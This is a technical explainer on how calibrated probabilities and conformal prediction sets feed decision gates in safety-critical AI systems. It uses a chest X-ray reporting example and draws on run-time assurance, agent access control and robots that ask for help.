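# Using Uncertainty Estimates in Decision Gates for Safety-Critical AI Systems

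## What a decision gate is and what uncertainty estimates tell it

A decision gate is a check that an AI system's proposed action must pass before it is carried out. Designers put gates into systems whose mistakes can hurt people, such as programs that read medical images, controllers that steer vehicles and software agents with access to hospital records. The gate receives the proposed action and evidence about the case, and it lets the action proceed or holds it back. That evidence usually includes an uncertainty estimate, a number or a set that expresses how uncertain the underlying prediction is. Two kinds are common. A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty measures how much of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model could supply.

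### From input to execution

A model takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and produces a prediction, such as a probability for each possible diagnosis. A proposer, which may be the same model or a separate agent, turns the prediction into a proposed action. The gate checks the proposed action, and the system executes it only if the gate admits it. An uncertainty estimator runs alongside the model and passes its output to the gate.

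When a model predicts that a chest X-ray is normal, its uncertainty estimate applies to that prediction. The decision gate has to determine whether to file a normal report and close the request, which changes what happens to the patient next.

For example, a hospital group might take 1,000 chest X-rays a day. The true state of each X-ray is normal, a minor finding that a doctor should record but need not treat at once, or an urgent finding. A model assigns a probability to each state. Whenever "normal" is the most probable, the system proposes to file a "normal" report that no radiologist will read. If the gate wrongly admits that proposal, a patient with a collapsed lung can go home with a normal report.

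The gate can do one of four things with each film. It can act, which sends out the report. It can refuse, which cancels the proposed report, as it should when a film is filed under the wrong patient's name. It can ask for information, such as an earlier film of the same patient or a side view, and decide again when that arrives. Or it can escalate, which adds the film to a radiologist's worklist.

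Much of the literature considers only two outcomes. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) defines a confidence gate as a rule that acts when a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise falls back to a safe default, such as manual review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a predictor coupled to a "rejector", which together return either the prediction or a rejection symbol. A rejection symbol alone doesn't specify what the hospital should do with the film, so the different ways of not acting need separate names. Work on language-model agents has similarly widened the range of outcomes. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces a development from agents that simply abstain when uncertainty is high to agents that investigate the source of the uncertainty or ask the user a clarifying question.

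The hospital group is invented, but products of this kind are on the market. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oxipit obtained the first European CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality. Its product, ChestLink, issues final reports "without any intervention from the radiologist", according to Oxipit's *Improve Diagnostic Quality*. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes EU clearance for a breast-screening system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a human reading them. Nash and colleagues explain that the United Kingdom still forbids the practice for X-rays because its radiation rules require a human to sign the report.

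Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and found that the share of films such a system can take off the worklist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, with an average of 42.3%. However, the system with the 99.8% share classified 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal films as normal. The review lists 28% for a Danish study of ChestLink, but this is the share of normal films that the system recognised (120 of 429). Those 120 films made up only 7.8% of all exams, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*.

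### What a stated probability means

Suppose the model assigns a film 0.74 for normal, 0.20 for a minor finding and 0.06 for an urgent one. These numbers should be read as probabilities only if they match observed frequencies, a property called calibration. Among all films that receive these three values, 74% should be normal, 20% should show a minor finding and 6% an urgent one, and the same should hold for every other combination of values the model produces. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) defines this condition as E[y | f(x) = p] = p, where f(x) is the forecast for input x and y is the true label, coded as a vector with 1 for the correct state and 0 for the others.

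When a forecast is calibrated, a decision-maker with no other information gets the best average result by treating it as true and choosing the action with the highest expected value. However, modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Doku cites research showing that they can be sharply overconfident and often need correction after training.

A calibrated model can also be useless to a gate. If 70% of films are normal, 25% show minor findings and 5% show urgent ones, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to every film is perfectly calibrated, because calibration describes groups of films that share a forecast. But a gate also needs forecasts that separate risky films from safe ones, and this model gives every film the same forecast.

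### Two sources of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

Radiology has no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, and Nash and colleagues note that the word may mean one thing for a young, healthy patient and another for an elderly patient with long-standing lung disease. One radiologist might label the elderly patient's film normal while another records a minor finding. Ten thousand more films labeled by the same two radiologists would teach the model to predict this disagreement but would not resolve it, so the uncertainty is aleatoric.

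Suppose that one of the hospitals installs a new X-ray machine, and its images have a contrast that no training film had. The patient's lungs may be clear, and any radiologist could see that, but the model has no basis for its output. This uncertainty is epistemic because labelled films from the new machine could remove most of it. Nash and colleagues list changes in imaging hardware among the reasons a deployed model's performance degrades.

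Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what information the model receives. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that cases from different classes may overlap because the input lacks a relevant feature. An earlier film might show that the elderly patient's shadow has been there for ten years, which would resolve the ambiguity. Asking for more information about a case can therefore resolve uncertainty that more training data would not. Their terms "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection" roughly correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but ambiguity rejection also covers the errors of a model too simple for its task, which a better model would fix.

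A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. A model can assign 0.50 to "normal" because radiologists disagree about similar films or because the film came from an unfamiliar machine. It can also assign 0.97 to a film from an unfamiliar machine. Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires another signal, often the disagreement among several separately trained models.

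### Building a conformal prediction set

Conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities but doesn't assume they are accurate. It sets a cut-off based on how the model performed on films with known answers. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, uses separate films for training and for setting the cut-off. The steps below show how the hospital group would apply it, using the score from the opening example in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

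1. Train the model on one collection of films and freeze it.
2. Collect 999 further films with known labels, none of which played a part in training. These are the calibration cases. (The name refers to adjusting a cut-off. It does not imply that the model's probabilities are calibrated.)
3. Give each calibration case a score: 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. If a film shows a minor finding and the model gave "minor" 0.62, the score is 0.38. A high score marks a bad miss.
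4. Choose the miscoverage level alpha, the highest acceptable probability that a set misses the truth. Take alpha = 0.1. With n calibration cases, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − alpha) in ascending order, rounded up to a whole number. For 999 cases that is 1,000 × 0.9, the 900th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.83.
5. For a new film, put into the set every label whose score would be 0.83 or less. Those are the labels with a probability of at least 0.17.

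The film with probabilities 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 gets the set {normal, minor}. Other films come out differently:

| Normal | Minor | Urgent | Conformal prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | {normal} |
| 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | {normal, minor} |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | {normal} |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | {normal, minor, urgent} |

The film in the third row has a lower probability of being normal than the one above it and a much higher probability of an urgent finding, yet its set is smaller because neither alternative reaches 0.17 on its own. A set with one member means only that the other labels fell below the cut-off, and they may still be too likely to ignore.

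The method depends on where the score for the new film's true label would rank if it were added to the 999 calibration scores. If the new film is the same sort of case as the calibration films, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, ignoring ties. It has a 0.9 probability of being among the lowest 900, in which case it is at or below the cut-off and the true label is in the set. This is also why the calibration films must be new to the model. A model tends to fit its training films too well, so using them would make the scores and the cut-off too low.

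### The guarantee and its condition

Write X for the new film, Y for its true label and C(X) for the set. The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha.

If no two scores tie, the probability that the set contains the true label, called coverage, is also at most 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1). For the hospital group, coverage therefore lies between 0.900 and 0.901.

The guarantee requires exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. In the example, each Z is a film with its true label, and the list consists of the 999 calibration cases plus the new one. Exchangeable cases all follow the same distribution, but they need not be independent; random draws without replacement from a finite archive are one example. Films from the old machine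 followed by a film from the new one are generally not exchangeable.

The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution, and for small samples as well as large ones. A poor model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise would yield valid sets, though the sets would be useless. The number of calibration cases, n, does limit how small alpha can usefully be. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that when alpha is below 1/(n + 1), the cut-off becomes infinite and every set includes every label. With 999 cases, the smallest usable alpha is 0.001.

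This coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over the random choice of calibration cases and new films. The cut-off from any one batch of 999 calibration cases can have long-run coverage somewhat above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point if the cases are independent and have no tied scores. At 1,000 films a day, the hospital group should expect about 100 sets a day to omit the true label. The guarantee does not limit how many of those 100 belong to patients with urgent findings, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this particular score tends to give too little coverage to hard groups of cases and too much to easy ones.

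### Where the idea comes from

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, given the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection, and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Forty years later, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this trade-off more systematically under the name selective classification, and from 2017 onwards researchers applied it to deep neural networks, as Doku recounts. That literature calls the share of cases answered "coverage", but "admission rate" is clearer for a gate because "coverage" has a different meaning for conformal sets. Conformal prediction developed separately, in work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders in the late 1990s, and the split version dates from 2002, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues.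 It has since been used in medicine. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses it in planning radiotherapy, where the answer is a radiation dose instead of a label. Unlike Chow's rule, which determines whether to answer or reject, conformal prediction produces a set and leaves the choice of action open.

A gate needs more than an uncertainty estimate to justify an action, even when the prediction is right. Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker who has a cough, weight loss and a normal chest X-ray. The model may correctly assign "normal" a probability of 0.99 and return the prediction set {normal}. The patient may still need a CT scan, and a "normal" report that no radiologist has read could end the investigation too early.

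## Which questions belong to the estimator and which to the gate

Whether the hospital should close the smoker's request depends partly on facts outside the image, such as why the doctor ordered the film and what has happened to the patient since. The uncertainty estimator has no access to those facts, so the gate has to check them. For the hospital group, the checks might look like this:

| What the gate checks | Question for the chest X-ray system |
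|---|---|
| Authority | Has the hospital allowed the system to file final reports for this department? |
| Intended use | Does the product's approval cover this patient and this reason for taking an X-ray? |
| Input quality | Is the film complete, properly exposed and under the right patient's name? |
| Reversibility | Could staff still recall the report before anyone acts on it? |
| Current state | Is the request still open, with no newer film or note? |

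The gate should take these facts from hospital records, not from the proposer, because an error or attack may have corrupted the proposer's output. Reversibility also affects how much evidence the gate should require. The gate can accept more uncertainty in a draft that a radiologist will read tomorrow than in a final report.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the same distinction for software agents: uncertainty estimates and conformal methods can supply evidence for an authorization, but nobody should treat them as the authorization itself. Shajari adds that evidence can be valid and still not apply to present conditions. A company might test a trading agent in calm markets and allow it to trade alone based on the results. If the market then crashes, the results are still correct but no longer justify that much freedom, so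 the system should lower the agent's limits or require human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed. Similarly, the hospital group's coverage measurements on films from its old X-ray machine remain correct after a new machine arrives, but they provide little evidence about coverage on the new machine's films.

A model's confidence cannot replace an independent check on the model. In *GURU*, an account of their own company's automation software, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, and that its confidence shares all of the model's blind spots.

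Access control for software agents is one example of this split. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes using a language model as a judge. When an agent requests access for a new task, the judge drafts the permissions it needs, computes a risk score and estimates its own uncertainty. If either number exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a security officer. The paper's examples use thresholds of 8.0 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. A request to isolate a hacked database gets 9.5 for risk and 0.75 for uncertainty, so a person must approve it. A request to count new sales leads and post the total gets 3.0 and 0.10, so the agent receives access immediately.

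Under this rule, a request with a risk of 9.5 and an uncertainty of 0.10 would still go to the officer, because low uncertainty cannot offset high risk. However, the same language model produces both numbers. The risk of each tool comes from a fixed list, but the judge determines which tools the task needs, so one error in interpreting the task could lower both the risk score and the uncertainty. Fleming and colleagues report no experiments and leave the calibration of the uncertainty estimate to future work.

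### A contract between the two

One team often builds the estimator and another builds the gate, and they can easily misread a number that has no agreed definition. Fleming and colleagues describe their uncertainty value as the model's confidence, then state that a value near 1 means high uncertainty. A programmer who followed the first description would send the low-uncertainty requests to the security officer and approve the high-uncertainty ones.

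Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend written contracts for such interfaces. A component that detects pedestrians, for example, should not just output "pedestrian". It should also pass on its evidence, the place and time for which the detection holds, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions in which the prediction should be reliable. A contract for the hospital group could be short:

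| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the estimate refers to | Whether a radiologist would label this film normal, minor or urgent |
| Population | Adults, X-rayed on the machines that supplied the calibration cases |
| Expiry | After four hours, or as soon as a new film or note arrives; for all films, when the model or a machine changes |
| Who sets alpha | The hospital's clinical safety officer, in writing |
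| Missing value | The system files no report, and the film goes to a radiologist |

The first entry keeps the gate from using the estimate to answer questions it wasn't calibrated for. The calibration labels came from radiologists reading films, so the estimate predicts what a radiologist would write, not whether the patient is healthy or needs a CT scan.

Alpha, the miscoverage level, needs a named owner because changing it can change the gate's decisions even if the gate's rules stay the same. Suppose a film can skip the radiologist only if its prediction set is {normal}. At alpha = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.83, so the film with probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 gets {normal, minor} and goes to a radiologist. If the developers raise alpha until the cut-off falls to 0.75, a label needs a probability of at least 0.25 to enter the set, so the same film gets {normal} and no radiologist reads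 it.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) studied robots that act when an uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise defer to a fallback. Across three benchmarks, moving the threshold changed the robots' behaviour far more than switching to a different uncertainty estimator. Someone accountable for the consequences should therefore choose the threshold, and developers should not hide it in the model's settings.

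*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) shows one way to separate the estimator from the gate. The model gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "to be decided", and the operator applies thresholds from a recorded, versioned policy kept outside the model. The operator can therefore make the system more cautious without retraining it. The system records each decision's input, model version, probabilities, threshold and final outcome. If the hospital group kept such records, an investigator could tell whether a wrongly filed report came from a bad estimate or a lax threshold.

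The last entry guards against a simple programming error, in which the gate reads a missing uncertainty value as zero and so treats a crashed estimator as if it had reported no uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" or a degraded status explicitly when their assumptions fail or their observations are unavailable.

### Required conditions and weighted scores

Once the gate has the estimate and the results of its own checks, it must combine them. Many systems add everything into a weighted score. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that this is unsafe when some requirements are essential. The proposal, called Right-to-Act, circulated in April 2026 under more than one title. It treats each requirement as a condition Cᵢ that a proposed action a either meets, Cᵢ(a) = 1, or fails, Cᵢ(a) = 0. The action may proceed only if

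C₁(a) = C₂(a) = … = Cₙ(a) = 1.

In every other case the outcome is "non-action", which can mean deferring, escalating or asking for information. Lavi calls this rule non-compensatory, because strength on one condition Cᵢ cannot make up for failure on another.

A weighted score allows exactly that kind of compensation. It has the form S(a) = w₁x₁(a) + … + wₘxₘ(a), where each signal xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the action proceeds if S(a) reaches a threshold θ. Let the hospital group give the model's confidence a weight of 0.6, image quality 0.2 and eligibility 0.2, with a threshold of 0.75. A film of a nine-year-old arrives, although the product's approval covers only adults. The model's confidence is 0.99, the image quality is 1 and eligibility is 0:

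0.6 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.794.

The score exceeds 0.75, so the system files a report it has no permission to file. Under Right-to-Act, the failed eligibility condition would have blocked the filing.

Lavi's proof generalises this example to any action that fails one required condition but whose other signals are strong enough for their weighted sum to reach θ. The score admits such an action and the all-conditions rule rejects it, so the two are not equivalent. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can fix this unless it effectively turns the score into a system of hard conditions.

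This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It also depends on the other weights being large enough to reach the threshold. In the example, those weights add up to 0.8, so any threshold above 0.8 would block every ineligible patient. Lavi's conclusion still holds only because a score with such a threshold counts as a system of hard conditions.

The practical case against the score is stronger. With a threshold of 0.81, the score excludes children and admits an adult's film of perfect quality once the model's confidence reaches about 0.68. The threshold therefore sets both who is eligible and how confident the model must be. A manager who lowers it to 0.75 to shorten the radiologists' worklist also lets children's films through, perhaps without noticing. With separate conditions, the hospital can change the required confidence without changing the age limit.

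Lavi lists possible categories of gate conditions, including authority, reversibility, timing and sufficient evidence, but leaves the specific conditions to each field. The paper's case study, about a platform that suspends user accounts, assumes that the score passes and that the system has not sufficiently verified the context, so it illustrates the rule without testing it.

Some conditions, such as whether the patient's age is in the record, are easy to state as yes or no. "Enough evidence" is harder, because a gate can make it Boolean only by putting a threshold on an uncertain estimate, for instance by requiring a probability of at least 0.95 for "normal". A film at 0.951 passes and a film at 0.949 fails, though the two are practically alike. And if the model is calibrated, one in twenty films at 0.95 is not normal. The all-conditions rule prevents a strong signal from outweighing a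 failed check, but the check can still be wrong.

Each added condition can also make the gate hold back more suitable films. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 1% of suitable films, the gate holds back 9.6% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The added safety may justify this, but radiologists have to read those films.

Separate checks can also miss the combined effect of two small errors. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that is about to approve a payment. Its record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, and the policy accepts scores up to 0.60 from that source. But the score may have come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52, and the current score may be up to 0.10 higher. Either error alone would leave the score within the limit, but together they could put it at 0.56, above the limit of 0.52.

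| Possible error | Score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Pass |
| Wrong source only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Pass |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Fail |

Their gate authorizes an action only if it would be safe under every combination of errors the designers consider plausible, so it sends this payment to a person for review. In tests that included real transaction data, the method eliminated the wrong approvals that ordinary gates made when errors stayed within the stated limits, and it still approved a useful share of actions automatically. It does not protect against errors larger than the designers allowed for.

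### When a check goes out of date

A gate can check every condition correctly and still admit an action that is wrong by the time it happens. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests to write to a shared file. The gate checks that the file is unlocked and allows the write. Another agent then locks the file, but the first agent's write still goes ahead because the system has already recorded its permission.

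Fernandez proves that, under certain assumptions, any system that decides and acts in two separate steps can fail like this. Whether the action is admissible must depend on a state that other processes can change at any moment between the two steps, and the gate must be unable to prevent or foresee the change. The proof also works only if the same action is admissible before the change and inadmissible after it. The written assumptions do not quite require this, but the file example satisfies it.

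The remedy is to check and act in a single indivisible step, which Fernandez calls an atomic decision boundary, so that the state cannot change in between. A lock or a database transaction can provide this if it covers both the check and the action. Checking again just before acting leaves less time for the state to change, but it can still change after the second check. A more sophisticated policy would not help, because the gate's decision was correct for the state it checked.

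These assumptions describe the worst case. If nothing else can change the state between the two steps, the gap does no harm, and if interference is rare, so are the failures. But hospital records change all day. The gate might admit a film at 10:02, and a nurse might add "sudden breathlessness" to the request at 10:03, before the system files the normal report at 10:04. To prevent this, the database could give every request a version number that changes with each edit. It would compare the current number with the one the gate checked and file the report only if they match, all in one transaction. This protects only against recorded changes, so it would not help if the patient got worse and nobody wrote it down.

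Shajari similarly numbers each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a system approves a trading order under version 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, so the system rejects the order when it reaches the front of the queue. A prototype with a simulated broker rejected such outdated orders. Shajari did not evaluate the stronger protection needed to prevent changes between the version check and the trade.

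The system still needs to check current conditions when a human approves an action. If the gate escalates a film at 9:00 and a radiologist approves the report at noon, the approval takes effect under the conditions at noon. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee only if the system rechecks the action and carries it out in one indivisible step when the approval arrives. In the access-control design of Fleming and colleagues, the security officer's approval gives the agent a pass that lasts, for example, ten minutes, and the approval can become outdated if conditions change during that time. Fleming and colleagues also suggest storing automatic approvals and reusing them for identical requests, which would skip the judge's fresh assessment.

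### Simplex and run-time assurance

Control engineers have long separated a capable but unverified component from the mechanism that keeps it safe. Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. In Simplex, an unverified controller normally runs the system, a monitor detects danger, and a simpler, verified backup controller takes over when necessary. Simplex belongs to a family of methods called run-time assurance.

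*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without information about why the pilot had stopped responding.

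Because of this independence, engineers can replace the main controller with a more complex one without verifying the safety mechanism again. But the monitor has to intervene while the backup can still succeed. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer stop in time.

Recent tests suggest that the design works on real hardware and need not slow a machine down. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a neural network controlled a small rover and the researchers threw a cardboard box into its path. The monitor, which relied on distance measurements, triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The researchers left uncertainty estimates to future work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions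 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which mobile robots stayed safe while the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

The drawback of a safety layer is excessive caution. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues studied this in a driving simulator in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They made a learned driving system miss a stationary obstacle and ran each test ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system driving alone crashed in all ten runs. Adding a safety layer that detected obstacles with laser measurements prevented every crash, but the car stopped and never finished its route.

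The researchers then moved the obstacle to just outside the lane, where it posed no danger. The learned system finished all ten routes. With the strictly separate safety layer, which could not tell which lane the obstacle was in, the car braked unnecessarily and finished only one. When they let the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven, again without a collision.

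Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified information of this kind. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles if the borrowed function is independent of the obstacle detector. The guarantee no longer holds if the borrowed output also feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could disable both the detector and its backup. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the cooperative design can be riskier than strict separation.

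The experiments assume correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. Independence may also be hard to achieve in practice. Here a single neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so a fault in a shared part could affect both. The proof defines independence only as neither function feeding into the other, which does not rule out such shared faults.

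The hospital group can copy only part of this design. Laser measurements and simple geometry can show that a sufficiently large object is ahead of a car, but no comparably simple, verified instrument can show from a chest X-ray that a lung has not collapsed. The gate can independently check eligibility and the state of the request, but it has to rely on the estimate for the diagnosis, with a radiologist as the backup.

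### The case against a strict split

The drop from ten completed routes to one shows how much a gate can reduce performance when it ignores information from the learned system. Similarly, an uncertainty estimator that produces the same output for every purpose may discard information needed for a particular decision. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) argues that the appropriate way to represent uncertainty depends on the decision's objective and on what the decision-maker knows.

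For example, the film with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 and the one with 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 both got the conformal set {normal}. A gate that receives only the set must treat them alike, although the stated probability of an urgent finding is fifteen times higher for the second film. If the hospital mainly fears sending home a patient with a collapsed lung, it would do better with an estimate built around urgent findings. Kiyani and colleagues proved the related result that the most useful prediction set depends on the decision-maker's utilities.

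The hospital group can accept this objection and still leave the decision to the gate. The clinical safety officer can tell the developers how serious each kind of error is, and the estimator can output all three probabilities along with the set. The gate still applies its own conditions, and the officer still sets alpha. The contract then needs one more entry, stating which action the developers built the estimate for and how serious they assumed each kind of error to be. This entry is needed because an estimate designed for closing requests may work poorly for deciding which film a radiologist should read first.

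## Turning a conformal prediction set into permission to act

A gate that receives the set {normal, minor} needs a rule for turning that list into a decision. The right decision depends on what each action would lead to in each possible state, and the hospital group can write this down as a table of utilities. A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. The values here are illustrative:

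| Action | Normal | Minor | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the report | 10 | 4 | −100 |
| Routine reading | 7 | 8 | −20 |
| Urgent reading | 3 | 4 | 9 |

A film sent for routine reading goes on the radiologist's ordinary worklist, and one sent for urgent reading goes to the top. Filing a "normal" report for a collapsed lung is by far the worst outcome. Sending that film for routine reading is also bad, because the patient waits.

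The gate could apply one of three rules:

- **Single-member rule:** admit the proposed action if the set has exactly one member and the action suits it.
- **All-members rule:** admit the proposed action if its utility reaches an agreed minimum for every member of the set.
- **Max-min rule:** find each action's worst utility over the set, and choose the action whose worst utility is highest.

Suppose the system proposes to file a report and the agreed minimum is 0. The rules then give these results, with the worst-case utility in brackets for the max-min rule:

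| Set | Single-member | All-members | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| {normal} | File | File | File (10) |
| {normal, minor} | Hold back | File | Routine reading (7) |
| {normal, urgent} | Hold back | Hold back | Urgent reading (3) |
| {normal, minor, urgent} | Hold back | Hold back | Urgent reading (3) |

The single-member rule treats {normal, minor} and {normal, urgent} alike because both sets have two members, but the max-min rule selects a different action for each. For {normal, minor}, the worst-case utilities of filing, routine reading and urgent reading are 4, 7 and 3, so the max-min rule selects a routine reading. For {normal, urgent}, they are −100, −20 and 3, so it selects an urgent reading.

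The all-members rule also takes consequences into account, but it can only accept or veto a proposal. With a minimum of 0, all three actions pass for {normal, minor}, and the system files the report because that is what it proposed. With a minimum of 5, the gate would hold the report back. Whenever the set contains the true state, an admitted action meets the minimum, so the probability of admitting an action below the minimum is at most alpha across all films. The failure rate among admitted actions alone can be higher than alpha.

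### KnowNo and the single-member rule

The best-known use of the single-member rule is KnowNo, a robotics method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). It lets a robot act on a clear instruction and ask a person about an unclear one. If the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, it should ask which one.

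KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters are used as scores. Split conformal prediction, with 400 calibration examples, turns the scores into a set of options. If the set has one member, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right option is missing. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong step only when the set omits the right one, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the robot's success rate.

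The KnowNo experiments used a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly stated preferences, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a threshold. That threshold was tuned to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
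|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its targets with fewer questions, though it asked at least one in 92% of the food-sorting trials. The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the robot's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly.

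These tests used Google's PaLM 2, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the help rates are mainly of historical interest. But a comparison with GPT-3.5, another old model, shows how conformal prediction compensated for a worse model by asking for help more often. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of their content. In the kitchen tasks, which were run without a physical robot, it still reached 87% correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

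Later work changed both the sets and the rule for acting on them. Ren and colleagues suggested building sets that have one member as often as possible, to reduce questions, and Wang, Sun and Dobriban published such a method in 2025. Other researchers based the rule on utilities instead of the number of members. KnowNo asks for help whether its set contains two brands of soda, either of which would do, or a plastic and a metal bowl. A rule based on utilities could let the robot fetch either soda but still make it ask about the bowls.

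### What the max-min rule guarantees

Kiyani and colleagues supplied the theory behind the max-min rule. They start from a policy a(x), which assigns an action to each input x, and a number ν(x) called a utility certificate. The certificate is a promise about the utility u of the action, and it must satisfy

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha.

The certificate is the utility that the action meets or exceeds with a probability of at least 1 − alpha. The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible. Under the max-min rule, the certificate is the chosen action's worst utility over the set, which is 7 for {normal, minor} and 3 for {normal, urgent}. The action delivers at least this utility whenever the set contains the true state. Like coverage, this probability is an average over all films.

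The max-min rule is also minimax optimal when the decision-maker has only the sets and their marginal coverage, meaning that no other rule based on the sets alone secures a higher average certificate under the worst data distribution that the coverage guarantee allows. Suppose the hospital chose a routine reading for {normal, urgent}. Every film with this set could be urgent without violating coverage, and each routine reading would then have a utility of −20, whereas an urgent reading has a utility of at least 3 whichever state is true. States outside the set cannot lower the certificate, because the certificate is allowed to fail with probability alpha. The proof assumes that alpha is below 0.5.

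This result leaves open whether the hospital loses anything by looking only at sets. Kiyani and colleagues prove that it loses nothing if its goal is to maximise value at risk, a measure from finance. The value at risk of an action is the highest utility that the action meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − alpha. For the film with probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, and alpha = 0.1, a routine reading yields a utility of at least 7 with probability 0.94, so its value at risk is 7. The value at risk is 4 for filing and 3 for an urgent reading.

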